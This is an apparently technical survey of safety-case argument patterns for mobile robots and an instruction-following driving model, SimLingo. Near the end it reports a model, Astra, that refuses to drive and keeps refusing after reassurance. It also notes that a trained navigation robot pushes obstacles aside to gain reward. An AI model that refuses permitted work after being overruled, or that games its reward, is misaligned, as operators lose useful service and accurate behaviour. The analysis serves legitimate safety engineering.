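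The monitor builds on the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. An unverified component runs the system while a simpler, verified one supervises it, and control switches to a verified fallback when the system approaches its safe limits. Adelard's monitor template has environmental, health and behaviour guards, along with recovery actions. As an invented example, the office robot's environmental guard might detect that the lights have gone out, its health guard that the scanner has stopped responding, and its behaviour guard that the robot is driving too fast towards a wall.

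A side-claim has to justify combining the guards, and Bloomfield and colleagues use defeaters to test it. Suppose the fire alarm sounds and the scanner fails while the robot is in front of an exit. The health guard would stop the robot, and the environmental guard would move it away from the exit. Each response is sensible alone, so the conflict would not show up in a case that covered only individual guards.

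SACE gives monitors less space, including them in stage 5 as an optional claim about the design. Hawkins and colleagues say that a monitor should be independent of the components it checks but may use the same inputs. The Scout Mini prototype, with its shared laser scanner, shows the danger of sharing inputs.

Adelard also thought harder about how people would use a template. It describes a range from the template for a legal will, where someone has already done the thinking and the user supplies the details, to a blank document with the formatting set up. Adelard wanted something in between, so it surrounded each argument with discussion and a list of likely defeaters, some of which came from two expert workshops in 2020. Early feedback was good, but Adelard had not yet filled in the templates for a specific vehicle when it published the final version.

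### Progress goals in the two sets

Neither set has a main goal that the robot does its job. In SACE, the job appears as context, where the description of the robot's capabilities helps define the operating context. The stage 1 pattern also includes a claim that the robot can "safely fulfil" those capabilities within its domain, but SACE has no goal that packages arrive. Like the hospital robot that never moved, an office robot that stays on its charger could satisfy G1, provided that the charger isn't in anyone's way. The analysis of the robot's decisions likewise marks "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard but doesn't mention the undelivered package.

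SACE does include a progress goal when inaction causes harm. In another of the guidance's examples, an automatic insulin pump could harm the patient by keeping the same rate when their blood sugar rises, so the team lists this as a hazardous scenario. The resulting requirement, that the pump responds whenever blood sugar rises, has the form of a progress goal. A team using SACE could also list an undelivered package as a hazard, as the rover team did with an unfinished inspection, but this would stretch the guidance's definition of a hazardous scenario, which requires an unsafe outcome.

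Adelard's templates come slightly closer. Requirements must be feasible, which Bloomfield and colleagues take to mean that a system can provide the required functions and be acceptably safe. This would rule out requirements that only a parked vehicle could meet, but it doesn't show that the finished vehicle provides any of those functions. Bloomfield and colleagues also allow a project to settle for partial functionality. They chose machines with "limited tension between operational needs and safety", so they largely avoided the conflict that made the rover difficult.

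A team could add a second top goal, such as "The robot delivers every package it accepts within fifteen minutes". The lower half of SACE's pattern would still work, because it traces requirements of any kind through a design to evidence. Stages 2 and 3 would need more work, since the team uses them to look for ways the robot could cause harm and would also have to look for ways it could fail to deliver. The team would then have to check the two sets of requirements against each other, because a safety requirement such as slowing down at every corner uses up some of the fifteen minutes.

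### Why use patterns, and when they mislead

The best argument for a pattern as large as SACE is its coverage. Engineers who begin with a proof about their controller can easily forget to discuss what happens outside the operating domain, but in SACE, G7 stays visibly empty until they do. Patterns also save effort and spread good practice between projects, as Paterson and colleagues point out. They make cases easier to compare too, because a reviewer who knows SACE can go straight to the argument attached to C2 in two cases and see which team looked harder for hazardous scenarios.

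The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which developed both SACE and AMLAS, says in *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* that they are in active use across several domains and recommended by regulators and government. Wide use would suggest that engineers find the patterns helpful, but it wouldn't show that the resulting arguments are sound.

The main danger is that a filled-in template looks like a complete argument even when it isn't, as the hospital's incomplete hazard list showed. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can have dangerous results. If the office team leaves the glass partitions out of its description of the domain, it can still attach a validation report to that description and fill in every box below it.

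Hawkins and colleagues answer part of this objection. They offer the top-level pattern as a general form that a real case must develop in more detail. At the assurance claim points, the team must defend the documents on which the argument depends. It must also validate the domain, the scenarios and the requirements. For the hazardous scenarios, this can mean extra analysis, such as simulation, or an independent review, in which a good reviewer who walked round the office would notice the glass.

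The reply is weaker where a document is used as evidence of its own quality. In the stage 2 pattern, one goal is that the team correctly analysed the robot's decisions, and the evidence is the report of that analysis. The argument relies mostly on a separate goal about validation, so the case depends heavily on how independent and thorough the validation was. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a valid argument to support every claim with evidence that is itself valid. Someone has to read the reports to judge whether they meet that requirement.

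Filling in the boxes correctly also requires checking what each goal claims, because the guidance contains a labelling error. In version 1.1, the text for stage 8 tells teams that use testing to fill in goal G8.2, but on the diagram G8.2 is the goal for formal verification. An engineer would probably notice the error, but a program that followed the text would file test results under a claim of mathematical proof. A check for empty boxes would not catch this, because every box would be filled.

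## Argument patterns and goal structures for four mobile robots

In *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case for Autonomous Inspection Robots*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) start from the robot doing its job, which is not a main goal in SACE. They derive argument patterns from mission patterns, which are standard descriptions of tasks such as visiting or patrolling, and first apply them to a robot that inspects road verges. The paper, which they call work in progress, contains initial proposals for the patterns and outlines how to build a reference assurance case from them.

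### The road-verge robot: from a mission pattern to a progress goal

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 recurring mission patterns, drawn from 245 mission descriptions in robotics papers published between 2013 and 2017. Each pattern has a plain statement of its purpose, known uses, links to related patterns and a template in temporal logic.

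They wanted templates because ordinary descriptions of missions are ambiguous and formulas are easy to get wrong. "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not mean in that order. If the order matters, an engineer might write

◇(kitchen ∧ ◇ office),

but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula. Menghi and colleagues add a second condition, ¬office U kitchen, where U means "until". The robot must then stay out of the office until it has been to the kitchen. They checked the catalogue against 1,251 existing mission formulas, and the patterns could produce 1,154 of them.

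The formulas below come from a pattern library in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), which draws partly on this catalogue. The goals for the verge robot are invented.

| Mission pattern | Formula | Goal | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | ◇ marker | The robot reaches marker 12. | Progress |
| Patrol | □◇ marker | The robot keeps returning to marker 12. | Progress |
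| Avoid | □ ¬road | The robot never enters the road. | Safety |
| Avoid until | ¬verge U lights | The robot stays off the verge until its warning lights are on. | Both |

The last pattern combines the two kinds because "until" also requires the lights to come on at some point.

A filled-in template is only a starting point for a goal. "Visit" requires the robot to be at the marker, so a robot that drives past with its camera off satisfies it. "Patrol" sets no limit on the time between visits, so a robot could return after one day, then two, then four, doubling the gap for ever. The author has to add the inspection itself and a deadline. For an invented verge with 40 markers, the result might be:

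- Goal: The robot inspects all 40 markers within six hours.
  - Context: The verge is dry and has no slope steeper than 1 in 10.
  - Assumption: No obstruction stays on the verge for more than ten minutes.
  - Strategy: Argue from three independent kinds of evidence.
    - Goal: The mission software meets the deadline in every run of the formal model. Solution: Model checker's result.
    - Goal: The simulated robot meets the deadline on varied ground. Solution: Simulation report.
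    - Goal: The real robot meets the deadline on a test verge. Solution: Trial report.

### How proof, simulation and trials corroborate one another

Abeywickrama and Fisher's team expects inspection robots to need several verification methods and proposes combining them in a corroborative approach. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) explains why one method is not enough. A model checker examines every possible run of a formal model, but the model leaves out much of the physics. A simulator includes more physics but samples only some of the runs. Physical experiments are the most realistic, but time, cost and the safety of volunteers limit their number.

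In a corroborative approach, engineers check the same requirement with each method and compare the results. If a proof shows that the robot always meets its deadline but the simulated robot misses it, the model, the simulator, the wording of the requirement or one of the tools must be wrong. The engineers find and correct the fault, then repeat the checks.

Simulation could reveal an error in the printed PRISM model of the patrol robot on the nuclear site. The robot should complete 90.4% of its patrols with a correct safety wrapper, but the model gives 93.2%. In 1,000 simulated patrols with a correct wrapper, the team would probably see about 904 successes, plus or minus 9, and would notice that the model predicted 932. Twenty physical patrols would be too few to reveal the error, because the expected number of successes is 18.1 at the correct rate and 18.6 at the model's rate.

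Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share an assumption. For example, if the simulator and the PRISM model both use a 2% chance of a critical reading, but the true figure is 10%, their results could agree closely and both be wrong.

Louise Dennis and her co-authors have built ECV2, a tool for this kind of comparison. According to *Dennis BibTeX References*, her publication list, they compared nine measurements from PRISM with the corresponding ones from a simulation of a nuclear inspection robot. ECV2 calculates how far the methods differ on each measurement and flags outliers, but an engineer still has to find out which method is wrong.

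Using all three methods may not close the gap between a simulated robot and a real one. Farrell and colleagues list proofs, runtime monitoring, simulation and physical testing for a robot arm that grasps space debris, but still describe the transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem.

### The Sheffield guide robot: where to stop

*Safety and Verification for a Mobile Guide Robot* (Aitken, McAree and colleagues, 2015) describes ROBO-GUIDE, a robot that leads people round a building at the University of Sheffield. Its main hazard was people falling over it when it was stationary, which the first hazard list in the hospital example left out. ROBO-GUIDE is based on the Pioneer LX, a wheeled robot only 45 centimetres tall. It can't press lift buttons, so it has to ask people for help.

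The team found three situations in which the robot stops and somebody could trip over it:

- H1: A person walks in front of it.
- H2: It waits for a lift, rides in one or waits behind a closed door.
- H3: Somebody deliberately blocks its way, for example to make it stop outside an office door.

The third is a misuse of a safety function. The robot stops to avoid hitting people, so anyone can turn it into an obstacle by standing in front of it.

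The team then defined eight operating states, including two for moving (one in clear areas and one near doors), three for parking and two for errors. The goal structure, with the wording shortened, argues that the robot stops in suitable places and warns people when it can't:

- Goal G1: ROBO-GUIDE is safe to operate in its normal surroundings.
  - Context C1: The people nearby may not know that the robot is there.
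  - Goal G2: ROBO-GUIDE is functionally safe.
    - Context C2: The hazard analysis.
    - Strategy S1: Argue over all the hazards.
      - Assumption A1: The hazard analysis succeeded.
      - Goal G3: The robot avoids collisions with people in normal operation.
        - Solution Sn1: Verification of collision detection.
      - Goal G4: The robot parks away from busy routes.
        - Solutions Sn2 and Sn3: Verification that the map identifies suitable areas, and that the robot avoids waiting in places such as doorways where possible.
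      - Goal G5: The robot gives an audible warning when it has to wait on a busy route.
        - Solutions Sn5 and Sn6: Results from the project's work on human-robot interaction.
      - Goal G6: The robot controls the other hazards of movement. (Undeveloped.)
        - Solution Sn7: A load cell on top of the robot, with verification that an overloaded robot will not move.

Aitken and colleagues offer this as a pattern for any robot that could trip people in a busy corridor. They describe it as the initial stage of a safety case, and most of its solutions are checks the team planned to make. The fragment is therefore more useful as a record of design decisions than as evidence that the robot is safe. For example, an engineer who later wants to remove the loudspeaker can see that G5 depends on it.

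Writing the argument led the team to use a load cell. The manufacturer forbids people to ride the robot and limits its load to 60 kilograms. A check for overloading covers only the second rule, because a child of 25 kilograms could ride without exceeding the limit. Stopping whenever the cell detects a rider also creates another way to cause H3, as the team's hazard table notes, because somebody can sit on the robot outside an office and leave it stopped there as a trip hazard.

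To rule out a robot that stays safe by parking for ever, Aitken and colleagues specify performance as well as safety. Three of their performance requirements concern the lift:

- □(in lift → ◇ on the correct floor)
- □(in lift → ◇ ¬in lift)
- □(¬on the correct floor → ◇ in lift)

Together these still don't ensure that the robot arrives. Suppose the lift carries it past the correct floor without letting it out, and it leaves on the floor above. It gets back in, passes the correct floor again and leaves on the floor below. If it repeats this for ever, it satisfies all three requirements and never leaves the lift where it should. The team needs a requirement that combines the first two:

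□(in lift → ◇(on the correct floor ∧ ¬in lift)).

Any proof of this would also need an assumption that somebody eventually presses the right button.

One of the requirements listed under safety also lacks a deadline. A robot near a door must "at some point in the future" enter either the state for moving near hazards or the state for serious errors, so it could block the door for an hour first and still meet the requirement.

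### The mobile ground robot: keeping an argument valid when the design changes

If ROBO-GUIDE gets a new route planner, its engineers have to work out which goals still hold. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that this kind of maintenance is largely manual, costly and error-prone, and that engineers tend to overestimate how much of the case a change affects.

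In *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019) use mathematical proof to carry old safety guarantees over to a new design. They work in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof). Their example is a mobile robot of the kind that carries goods in a warehouse or hospital, though they model only its movement.

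Gleirscher and colleagues' first pattern constructs an argument from a model of the robot, assumptions about its surroundings, and guarantees about its behaviour. The top claim is that the robot is safe relative to the model. To support it, the author must show that the guarantees deal with the hazards and that the model meets the guarantees. The second pattern extends an existing argument to a more detailed model. Gleirscher and colleagues use it twice, to extend a first case, AC0, to AC1 and then to AC2.

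AC0 is almost empty. Its model has a single variable, harm, which starts as false, and a movement that leaves it unchanged. The guarantee that the robot does no harm is therefore true, but the team says this is nowhere near a compelling argument.

AC1 adds locations. Let p be the robot's location, and let occ(x) mean that something else occupies location x. To move, the robot chooses a different location that is free, called aim, and then p becomes aim. A "retrieve function" translates the old variable into the new ones:

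harm = occ(p).

In AC1, then, harm means that the robot and another object are in the same place.

For the old safety guarantees to survive, Gleirscher and colleagues require five things:

1. Both models are well formed. For example, every step preserves the model's invariant, and some step is always possible.
2. The old case is valid.
3. The new model refines the old one. Its invariant must imply the old invariant, and each of its steps must correspond to a step that the old model allowed.
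4. The new case assumes no more about the surroundings than the old one did.
5. Any new guarantees hold in the new model.

The third condition is easy to check by hand for AC1. The old invariant, ¬harm, translates to ¬occ(p), which is also the new invariant. Before a move, occ(p) is false, and it stays false because the robot moves only to a free location. In the old model's terms, harm stays false, which the old movement allowed. If a programmer removed the check that aim is free, a move could change harm from false to true. The old model has no such step, so the proof would fail and the team would know that the old guarantee no longer held.

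The direction of this correspondence follows the team's formula, and the safety result depends on it. Their prose reverses it, as if the new model had to match every step of the old one.

The fourth condition is harder to follow in the published example. AC1 assumes that at least one location is free, but nothing in the printed version of AC0 implies this. If AC0 assumed nothing about locations, AC1 would assume more than AC0, and the condition would fail. Gleirscher and colleagues report that they proved the condition, and refer readers to supplementary material for more detailed models.

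AC1 also assumes that nothing enters the chosen location while the robot is on its way there. The paper describes this as realistic if locations are close together and other objects move slowly. But a robot moving at half a metre per second takes one second to travel half a metre, and a person can walk more than a metre in that time.

Progress guarantees don't carry over automatically. Suppose the old robot could go to A, B or C, and its assurance case guaranteed that it could reach C. A new version goes only to A or B. The old model already allowed every move the new version makes, so the safety guarantees still hold, but the new version can't reach C. The team therefore leaves engineers to translate progress guarantees by hand and prove them again.

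Gleirscher and colleagues write the progress guarantee with the symbol ◇, but define it to mean that at least one possible run reaches the desired state, so even a proved guarantee is weaker than it looks. A robot that could reach its destination but might circle for ever would satisfy this definition.

AC2 adds route planning and emergency braking. It replaces "the robot's location is free" with "the planned route is clear for at least the braking distance". It also guarantees that each normal movement brings the robot closer to its destination. The team notes that the robot is sure to arrive only if its routes eventually stop becoming blocked.

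The proofs in Isabelle are the evidence at the bottom of each case. The extension pattern leaves undeveloped the claim that the guarantees deal with the hazards, and the team treats the match between the model and a real robot as outside the paper's scope. A reviewer also has to judge the retrieve function, because Isabelle can confirm that the translation preserved a guarantee but not that "harm" still means what the hospital meant by it. Under the retrieve function for AC1, for example, a robot parked across a fire door does no harm as long as nothing else is in its location.

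### The robot with learned navigation: generated edge cases as evidence

Gleirscher and colleagues could write their robot's movement rule in one line. A navigation system that learns by trial and error has no such rule to use in a proof, so its engineers rely more on tests. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use language models to write difficult tests for a simulated robot, based on edge cases, which are rare situations near the boundary of the operating domain.

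The robot drives around a circular room with numbered tiles along the wall. It has to visit the tiles in ascending order without hitting obstacles. Its scanner has seven beams and no view to the rear. In training it earned one point for each correct tile and lost one point for a collision or a wrong tile, plus a tiny amount for every step. Each run ends after 5,000 steps if the robot hasn't finished.

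The top goal, G1, is that the robot demonstrably avoids collisions with infrastructure. Following the last stage of SACE, the team splits G1 into three verification subgoals for the navigation system, and splits those into six more about generating and evaluating scenarios. Eight solutions are at the bottom of the structure. The paper focuses on four of them: the test measurements, a log of failures and collisions, a set of newly identified edge cases, and a hazard report. Decisions about retraining the robot or adding a runtime monitor come later.

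The requirement behind G1 is zero collisions, but training penalizes a collision by no more than the reward for one tile. A robot that is boxed in with ten tiles left can therefore gain nine points by pushing an obstacle aside. Hodge and colleagues have observed that a trapped robot either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle out of the way.

One language model writes four scenarios at a time, each giving the positions of tiles and obstacles. A second model criticises them and the first revises them. The team uses two different models because a single model approved its own work too readily. The simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the system prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise it prompts for different ones. The whole process runs on one laptop.

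**What the tests found.** The team compared 512 generated scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones, for a total of 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in roughly 80% of the random runs. It succeeded less often in the generated scenarios and hit more obstacles. These are the three scenarios with the lowest average reward, followed by the one with the highest:

| Generated scenario | Average reward | Collisions in 50 runs | Timeouts | Wrong tiles |
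|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of obstacles near the start, revised | −105.8 | 89 | 15 | 7 |
| Cluster of obstacles near the start | −42.9 | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| "Curriculum" navigation | −40.2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Loop round the perimeter | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison doesn't show that the language models produced cleverer layouts, because their scenarios usually had the maximum of 20 tiles and 10 obstacles, while the random scenarios had anywhere from 1 to 20 tiles. If the robot had a 2% chance of failing on the way to each tile, whatever the layout, it would complete 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of runs with 20 tiles, but 81% of runs with a random number of tiles. A fairer baseline would place 20 tiles and 10 obstacles at random.

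The number of tiles probably also explains why the typical reward was higher in the generated scenarios even though the robot failed more often, a result that puzzled the team. Each tile is worth a point, so a robot can earn nearly 20 points in a room with 20 tiles and only about 5 in a room with 5. Hodge and colleagues suggest instead that some revised scenarios had become too easy.

The rewards in the table don't match the collision counts. In the third scenario, the step penalties, six collisions and ten wrong tiles could subtract at most about 3.3 points per run on average, so a reward of −40.2 is impossible under the stated rules. One explanation would be that the robot loses a point at every step while it remains in contact with something, and the log records this as one collision. The team would have to settle this before using the log as a solution in the safety case. It can't replay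 the runs to check, because the detailed logs were too large to keep.

The hazard report also relies on descriptions written by the language model. The report names dense clusters near the starting point as a trigger for failures. But according to the descriptions, the revision had reduced the obstacles near the start in the worst scenario, and the third scenario has fewer obstacles in the centre, where the robot starts. An engineer should check the diagnosis against the actual coordinates before accepting it. The models also sometimes placed more than ten obstacles, despite their instructions. Failures in those rooms are outside the stated operating domain, so they don't count directly against G1.

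A single collision inside the operating domain refutes the claim of zero collisions for the simulated robot. In assurance case terms, each failing scenario is a defeater, and it is useful because anyone can run it again. The test results therefore support the claim that the team looked for weaknesses and found some, but they count against G1.

The tests can't provide a failure rate for the robot in service. The language models choose unusual layouts on purpose, so the share that the robot fails doesn't show how often it would meet such layouts at work. The models also covered the room less evenly than the random method did, often placing obstacles along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods and acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage. Repeating a layout 50 times can also miss failures. If the robot fails 2% of the time on that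 layout, there is about a 36% chance that all 50 runs will succeed.

The obstacles never moved on their own, and the tests used no physical robot. The team plans to add moving obstacles and physical tests, and to train the robot on the scenarios it failed. Passing those scenarios after training would show only that the robot had learned them, so the safety case would need new scenarios to test whether it had learned to avoid collisions more generally.

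## A driving system that must follow good instructions and refuse bad ones

Unlike Hodge and colleagues' robot, which always had the same task, a car that takes instructions from its passengers keeps getting new tasks, some of them dangerous. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for such a car, SimLingo, which exists only in simulation. They work at York University in Toronto and the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, and none of them developed SimLingo.

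SimLingo is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single neural network that takes in camera images and language and outputs driving actions. It learns from examples how the three are related, so no programmer writes a rule for what "turn left" means.

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the driving system *SimLingo* at the driverless-car company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. The model receives an image from a front-facing camera, the car's speed, directions and a text prompt. It writes a short comment on what the car should do, then predicts where the car should be every quarter of a second and which path it should take. Two conventional controllers turn these predictions into steering and acceleration.

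The prompt can include a flag that changes how the model treats instructions. With the flag on, the model should predict driving that matches any instruction, even one to hit a traffic cone. Researchers use this setting to test whether the model understands language, and they do not carry out the predicted driving. With the flag off, the model should reject unsafe instructions. A safety case for a car in use therefore depends on the flag being off. Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is "in action mode", which presumably means that the flag is off.

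### Instructions as a source of hazards

A conventional driverless car can cause harm by misjudging the road. A car that takes instructions can also cause harm by obeying a dangerous one, even if it judges the road correctly. Yu and colleagues give the example of a passenger telling the car to reverse, which could kill a pedestrian if the car obeys without checking properly. Instructions to turn, accelerate or overtake can be dangerous in the same way.

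The wording of instructions also affects driving performance. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) replayed the same simulated routes with differently worded instructions for two other language-guided driving systems, LMDrive and BEVDriver. On short routes, harmless rephrasing cut LMDrive's driving score from 70 to 55 out of 100, and contradictory orders such as "Ignore the navigation and turn right" cut it to 37. On longer routes, rephrasing and typing errors raised LMDrive's score, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

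On the short routes, rephrasing the instructions reduced performance mostly because routes were left unfinished. Collisions and traffic violations hardly changed. When BEVDriver received vague instructions, its penalties for violations fell, but it completed only 62% of the distance instead of 81%. In a safety case that counted only violations, the vague instructions would look like an improvement.

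### From system functions to goals

Yu and colleagues call their method RAISE. They began by defining the system, stating their assumptions and listing five functions:

- SF1: SimLingo processes information from the camera properly.
- SF2: It reaches the specified destination.
- SF3: It comments on the current driving scenario.
- SF4: It is "able to align the action space".
- SF5: It rejects dangerous instructions.

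They then applied Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA), a standard method in the car industry. They listed the ways each function could fail and considered the effects in nine scenarios: at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. With five functions, this gives at least 5 × 9 = 45 combinations of failure and scenario. The team assessed how severe, likely and controllable each hazardous event was, and wrote safety goals for the top-priority events.

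HARA normally covers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues added "Safe Events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction in each scenario. They didn't rate the risks of these events because they regarded them as non-hazardous. But wrongly refusing a safe instruction can be dangerous. If a passenger sees a child whom the camera has missed and tells the car to stop, the car may hit the child if it refuses. An analysis that rates only failures to reject bad instructions would overlook this risk.

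Next, the team turned the functions into goals. The top of the argument, with shorter wording and some steps left out, looks like this:

- Goal G1.1: SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
  - Context C1.1: SimLingo runs in CARLA, a driving simulator.
  - Context C1.2: It is a closed-loop system, so its actions affect what it sees next.
  - Context C1.4: Vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.
  - Context C1.6: Its sensor is a camera.
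  - Strategy S1.1: Split the claim into subgoals.
    - Goal G3.2: SimLingo rejects dangerous user instructions.
    - Goal G3.3: SimLingo accepts safe user instructions.

Some of the functions are too vague to be good goals. A reviewer can't test whether SimLingo processes information "properly" without a standard for what counts as proper, and it is unclear what observation would show that SF4 is false.

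G3.2 comes directly from SF5, but none of the five functions mentions accepting safe instructions. Yu and colleagues derived G3.3 from the need to reach the destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. G3.3 is a progress goal, like the hospital robot's goal of making deliveries, although they call it a safety goal.

### The reject and accept patterns

The final step was to develop G3.2 and G3.3 with two argument patterns, "Reject Instruction" and "Accept Adequate Instructions". The team based the patterns on SimLingo and on scenarios from other systems such as LMDrive. Each pattern splits a general goal by driving scenario. In simplified form, they are:

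- Goal: {Car} rejects dangerous user instructions.
  - Strategy: Argue over each driving scenario.
    - Goal, repeated for each {scenario}: {Car} rejects {dangerous instruction} in {scenario}.
      - Solution: {evidence}.

- Goal: {Car} accepts safe user instructions.
  - Strategy: Argue over each driving scenario.
    - Goal, repeated for each {scenario}: {Car} accepts {safe instruction} in {scenario}.
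      - Solution: {evidence}.

Reversing and turning, two of the instructions Yu and colleagues mention, could fill the blanks as follows. The wording of the lower goals is invented.

- Goal G3.2: SimLingo rejects dangerous user instructions.
  - Goal: SimLingo rejects an instruction to reverse when a pedestrian is behind the car. (Undeveloped.)

- Goal G3.3: SimLingo accepts safe user instructions.
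  - Goal: SimLingo accepts an instruction to turn left at an intersection when the way is clear. (Undeveloped.)

The two top goals can also be written in temporal logic:

- Reject: □(dangerous instruction → ¬carried out)
- Accept: □(safe instruction → ◇ carried out)

A car that refuses every instruction satisfies the first formula but violates the second as soon as a passenger asks for something safe. A car that obeys every instruction does the reverse. Overall accuracy could hide either fault. For example, if 1 instruction in 100 is dangerous, a car that always obeys responds correctly 99% of the time.

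Blanket refusal is a practical problem. *DrivingBench* (2026) asked AI models to drive a real Toyota Corolla. One model, Astra, would start refusing before it had used any of the tools. Reassuring it didn't help, even by telling it that a licensed driver had a foot poised over the brake. An assistant that refused everything would get full marks on *DriveSafe* (2026), which tests the text answers of driving assistants, because every prompt in it calls for a refusal or a safer suggestion.

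The pair of patterns prevents this mistake and is the most useful idea in the paper, but it doesn't replace a goal about arriving. SimLingo can drive to a series of GPS points without any instructions from a passenger, so a version that ignored its passengers might still reach the destination and so satisfy SF2 while failing G3.3.

The two patterns also have to work together within each scenario, such as reversing. SimLingo has only a front-facing camera, so it can't see a pedestrian behind the car. It could meet the reject goal by refusing every instruction to reverse, but it would then fail the matching accept goal when the road behind is clear. More training wouldn't fix this, so the engineers would have to add a rear sensor or exclude reversing from the operating domain.

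Sorting instructions into safe and dangerous is harder than the patterns suggest. As Yu and colleagues point out, safety depends heavily on context, so the same words can belong under either goal. An instruction can also become dangerous while the car is carrying it out. For example, overtaking may be safe when the passenger asks for it but dangerous three seconds later, when an oncoming car appears. The argument therefore needs a goal about abandoning an instruction the car has already accepted.

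### What evidence could support the two goals

In RAISE, the engineer finds a solution in the system's documents for each of the lowest goals. Yu and colleagues say that these goals can help safety professionals identify remaining deficits, but they don't name a goal with a deficit in their discussion, and they quote no test results. Their algorithm has no step for a goal without suitable evidence, so an engineer who followed it literally would attach a solution to every goal and mark none as undeveloped.

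The published tests of SimLingo leave clear deficits under both goals. Renz and colleagues trained the model to reject unsafe instructions but report no rejection rate, which is the figure G3.2 needs most. To label training instructions as safe or unsafe, they simulated the resulting drive and checked for collisions over the next ten recorded steps. That is about 2.5 seconds at the dataset's four frames per second, and an overtaking manoeuvre can take longer. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths whatever SimLingo did, which doesn't match the random behaviour assumed in C1.4.

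*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides a small outside test of rejection, in which SimLingo and five other models each received six requests that conflicted with safety or were not feasible. A moving car has to do something after it refuses, so the correct response was sometimes a safe fallback or a restricted version of the request. Only 3 of the 36 runs succeeded, all in cases that called for a refusal. Two of the three were LMDrive's, so SimLingo succeeded at most once. Six cases are too few to estimate a rejection rate, but this result counts against G3.2.

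There is more evidence about following instructions. You et al. tested feasible requests in pairs, such as turning left and going straight on at the same junction. A model that always turns left succeeds at half of these requests but never at both requests in a pair.

| Test of SimLingo | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving matches the instruction | Renz and colleagues | 72.96% |
| Car completes the request in CARLA | You and colleagues | 7.81% (30 of 384) |
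| Car completes both requests of a pair in CARLA | You and colleagues | 1.04% (2 of 192) |
| Car completes both requests of a pair in reconstructed real scenes | You and colleagues | 3.33% (1 of 30) |

The 72.96% score is weak evidence for G3.3. Renz and colleagues measured it with the flag on, when the model is supposed to follow every instruction, and some of the instructions were to drive into objects. A high score on those instructions shows that the model can interpret them, but not whether it would refuse them in use. The model also only predicted the driving and didn't carry it out. The test for a lane change was lenient, because the predicted end point only had to be closer to the correct end point than to where the car would have gone without the instruction. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, a predicted move of 1.8 metres sideways would pass, even though it leaves the car astride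 the line.

The 7.81% figure probably understates how well SimLingo follows simple instructions. The requests used by You and colleagues included parking in a numbered space and visiting two places in order, which are unlike SimLingo's training instructions. They also adapted SimLingo's inputs for their test and ran each request with only one random seed. SimLingo succeeded in 13.54% of runs that asked for a single manoeuvre, such as a turn or lane change. Under a looser definition of success, it completed 48.70% of all the CARLA requests.

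At one junction, SimLingo went straight on for all three wordings of the request to do so, but turned left for only one of the three wordings of the request to turn left. An argument that cited only the successful left turn would leave out the two failures. Supporting the left-turn goal would require evidence from several wordings, and from the opposite request at the same junction.

SimLingo's developers had already found a case that defeats another accept goal. The model had never seen a U-turn in training and couldn't make one when told to. U-turns are one of Yu and colleagues' nine scenarios, so the accept goal for that scenario should stay undeveloped until somebody retrains the model.

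### Whether simulated driving can support "sufficiently safe"

Neither subgoal has enough support, so G1.1 doesn't either. Even strong simulator results would leave a gap. Under context C1.1, the claim is about SimLingo in CARLA, where no real person can get hurt. Simulator results are direct evidence for that claim, but it is of little use to anyone deciding whether to put the car on a road. To extend the claim to real roads, the author would have to argue that the simulator represents them well enough. The contexts that Yu and colleagues discuss also include no acceptance criterion for "sufficiently safe".

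SimLingo's best-known results come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long and built around difficult situations. SimLingo completed 67.27% of them without a collision or traffic violation, and its average driving score was 85.07 out of 100. The driving score for a route is

percentage of route completed × penalty factors.

The factor is 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.70 for each red light. A route with no violations scores 100, so the average score on the remaining routes was

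(85.07 − 67.27) / (1 − 0.6727) ≈ 54.

A car that hits one pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops harmlessly halfway. The score mixes safety with progress, so anyone who needs evidence for G3.2 or G3.3 has to go back to the individual runs.

Yu and colleagues also cite results on the CARLA Leaderboard, a separate competition with longer routes, as evidence that VLA systems perform well. The SimLingo entry there was a smaller version with no language ability, so its result can't support a goal about instructions. It set a record with a score of 6.87 out of 100, and on average completed 18% of each route. Renz and colleagues had programmed it to stop after a fixed distance, because on long routes the penalties for driving further can outweigh the gain. The result is therefore also poor evidence that the car can reach a destination.

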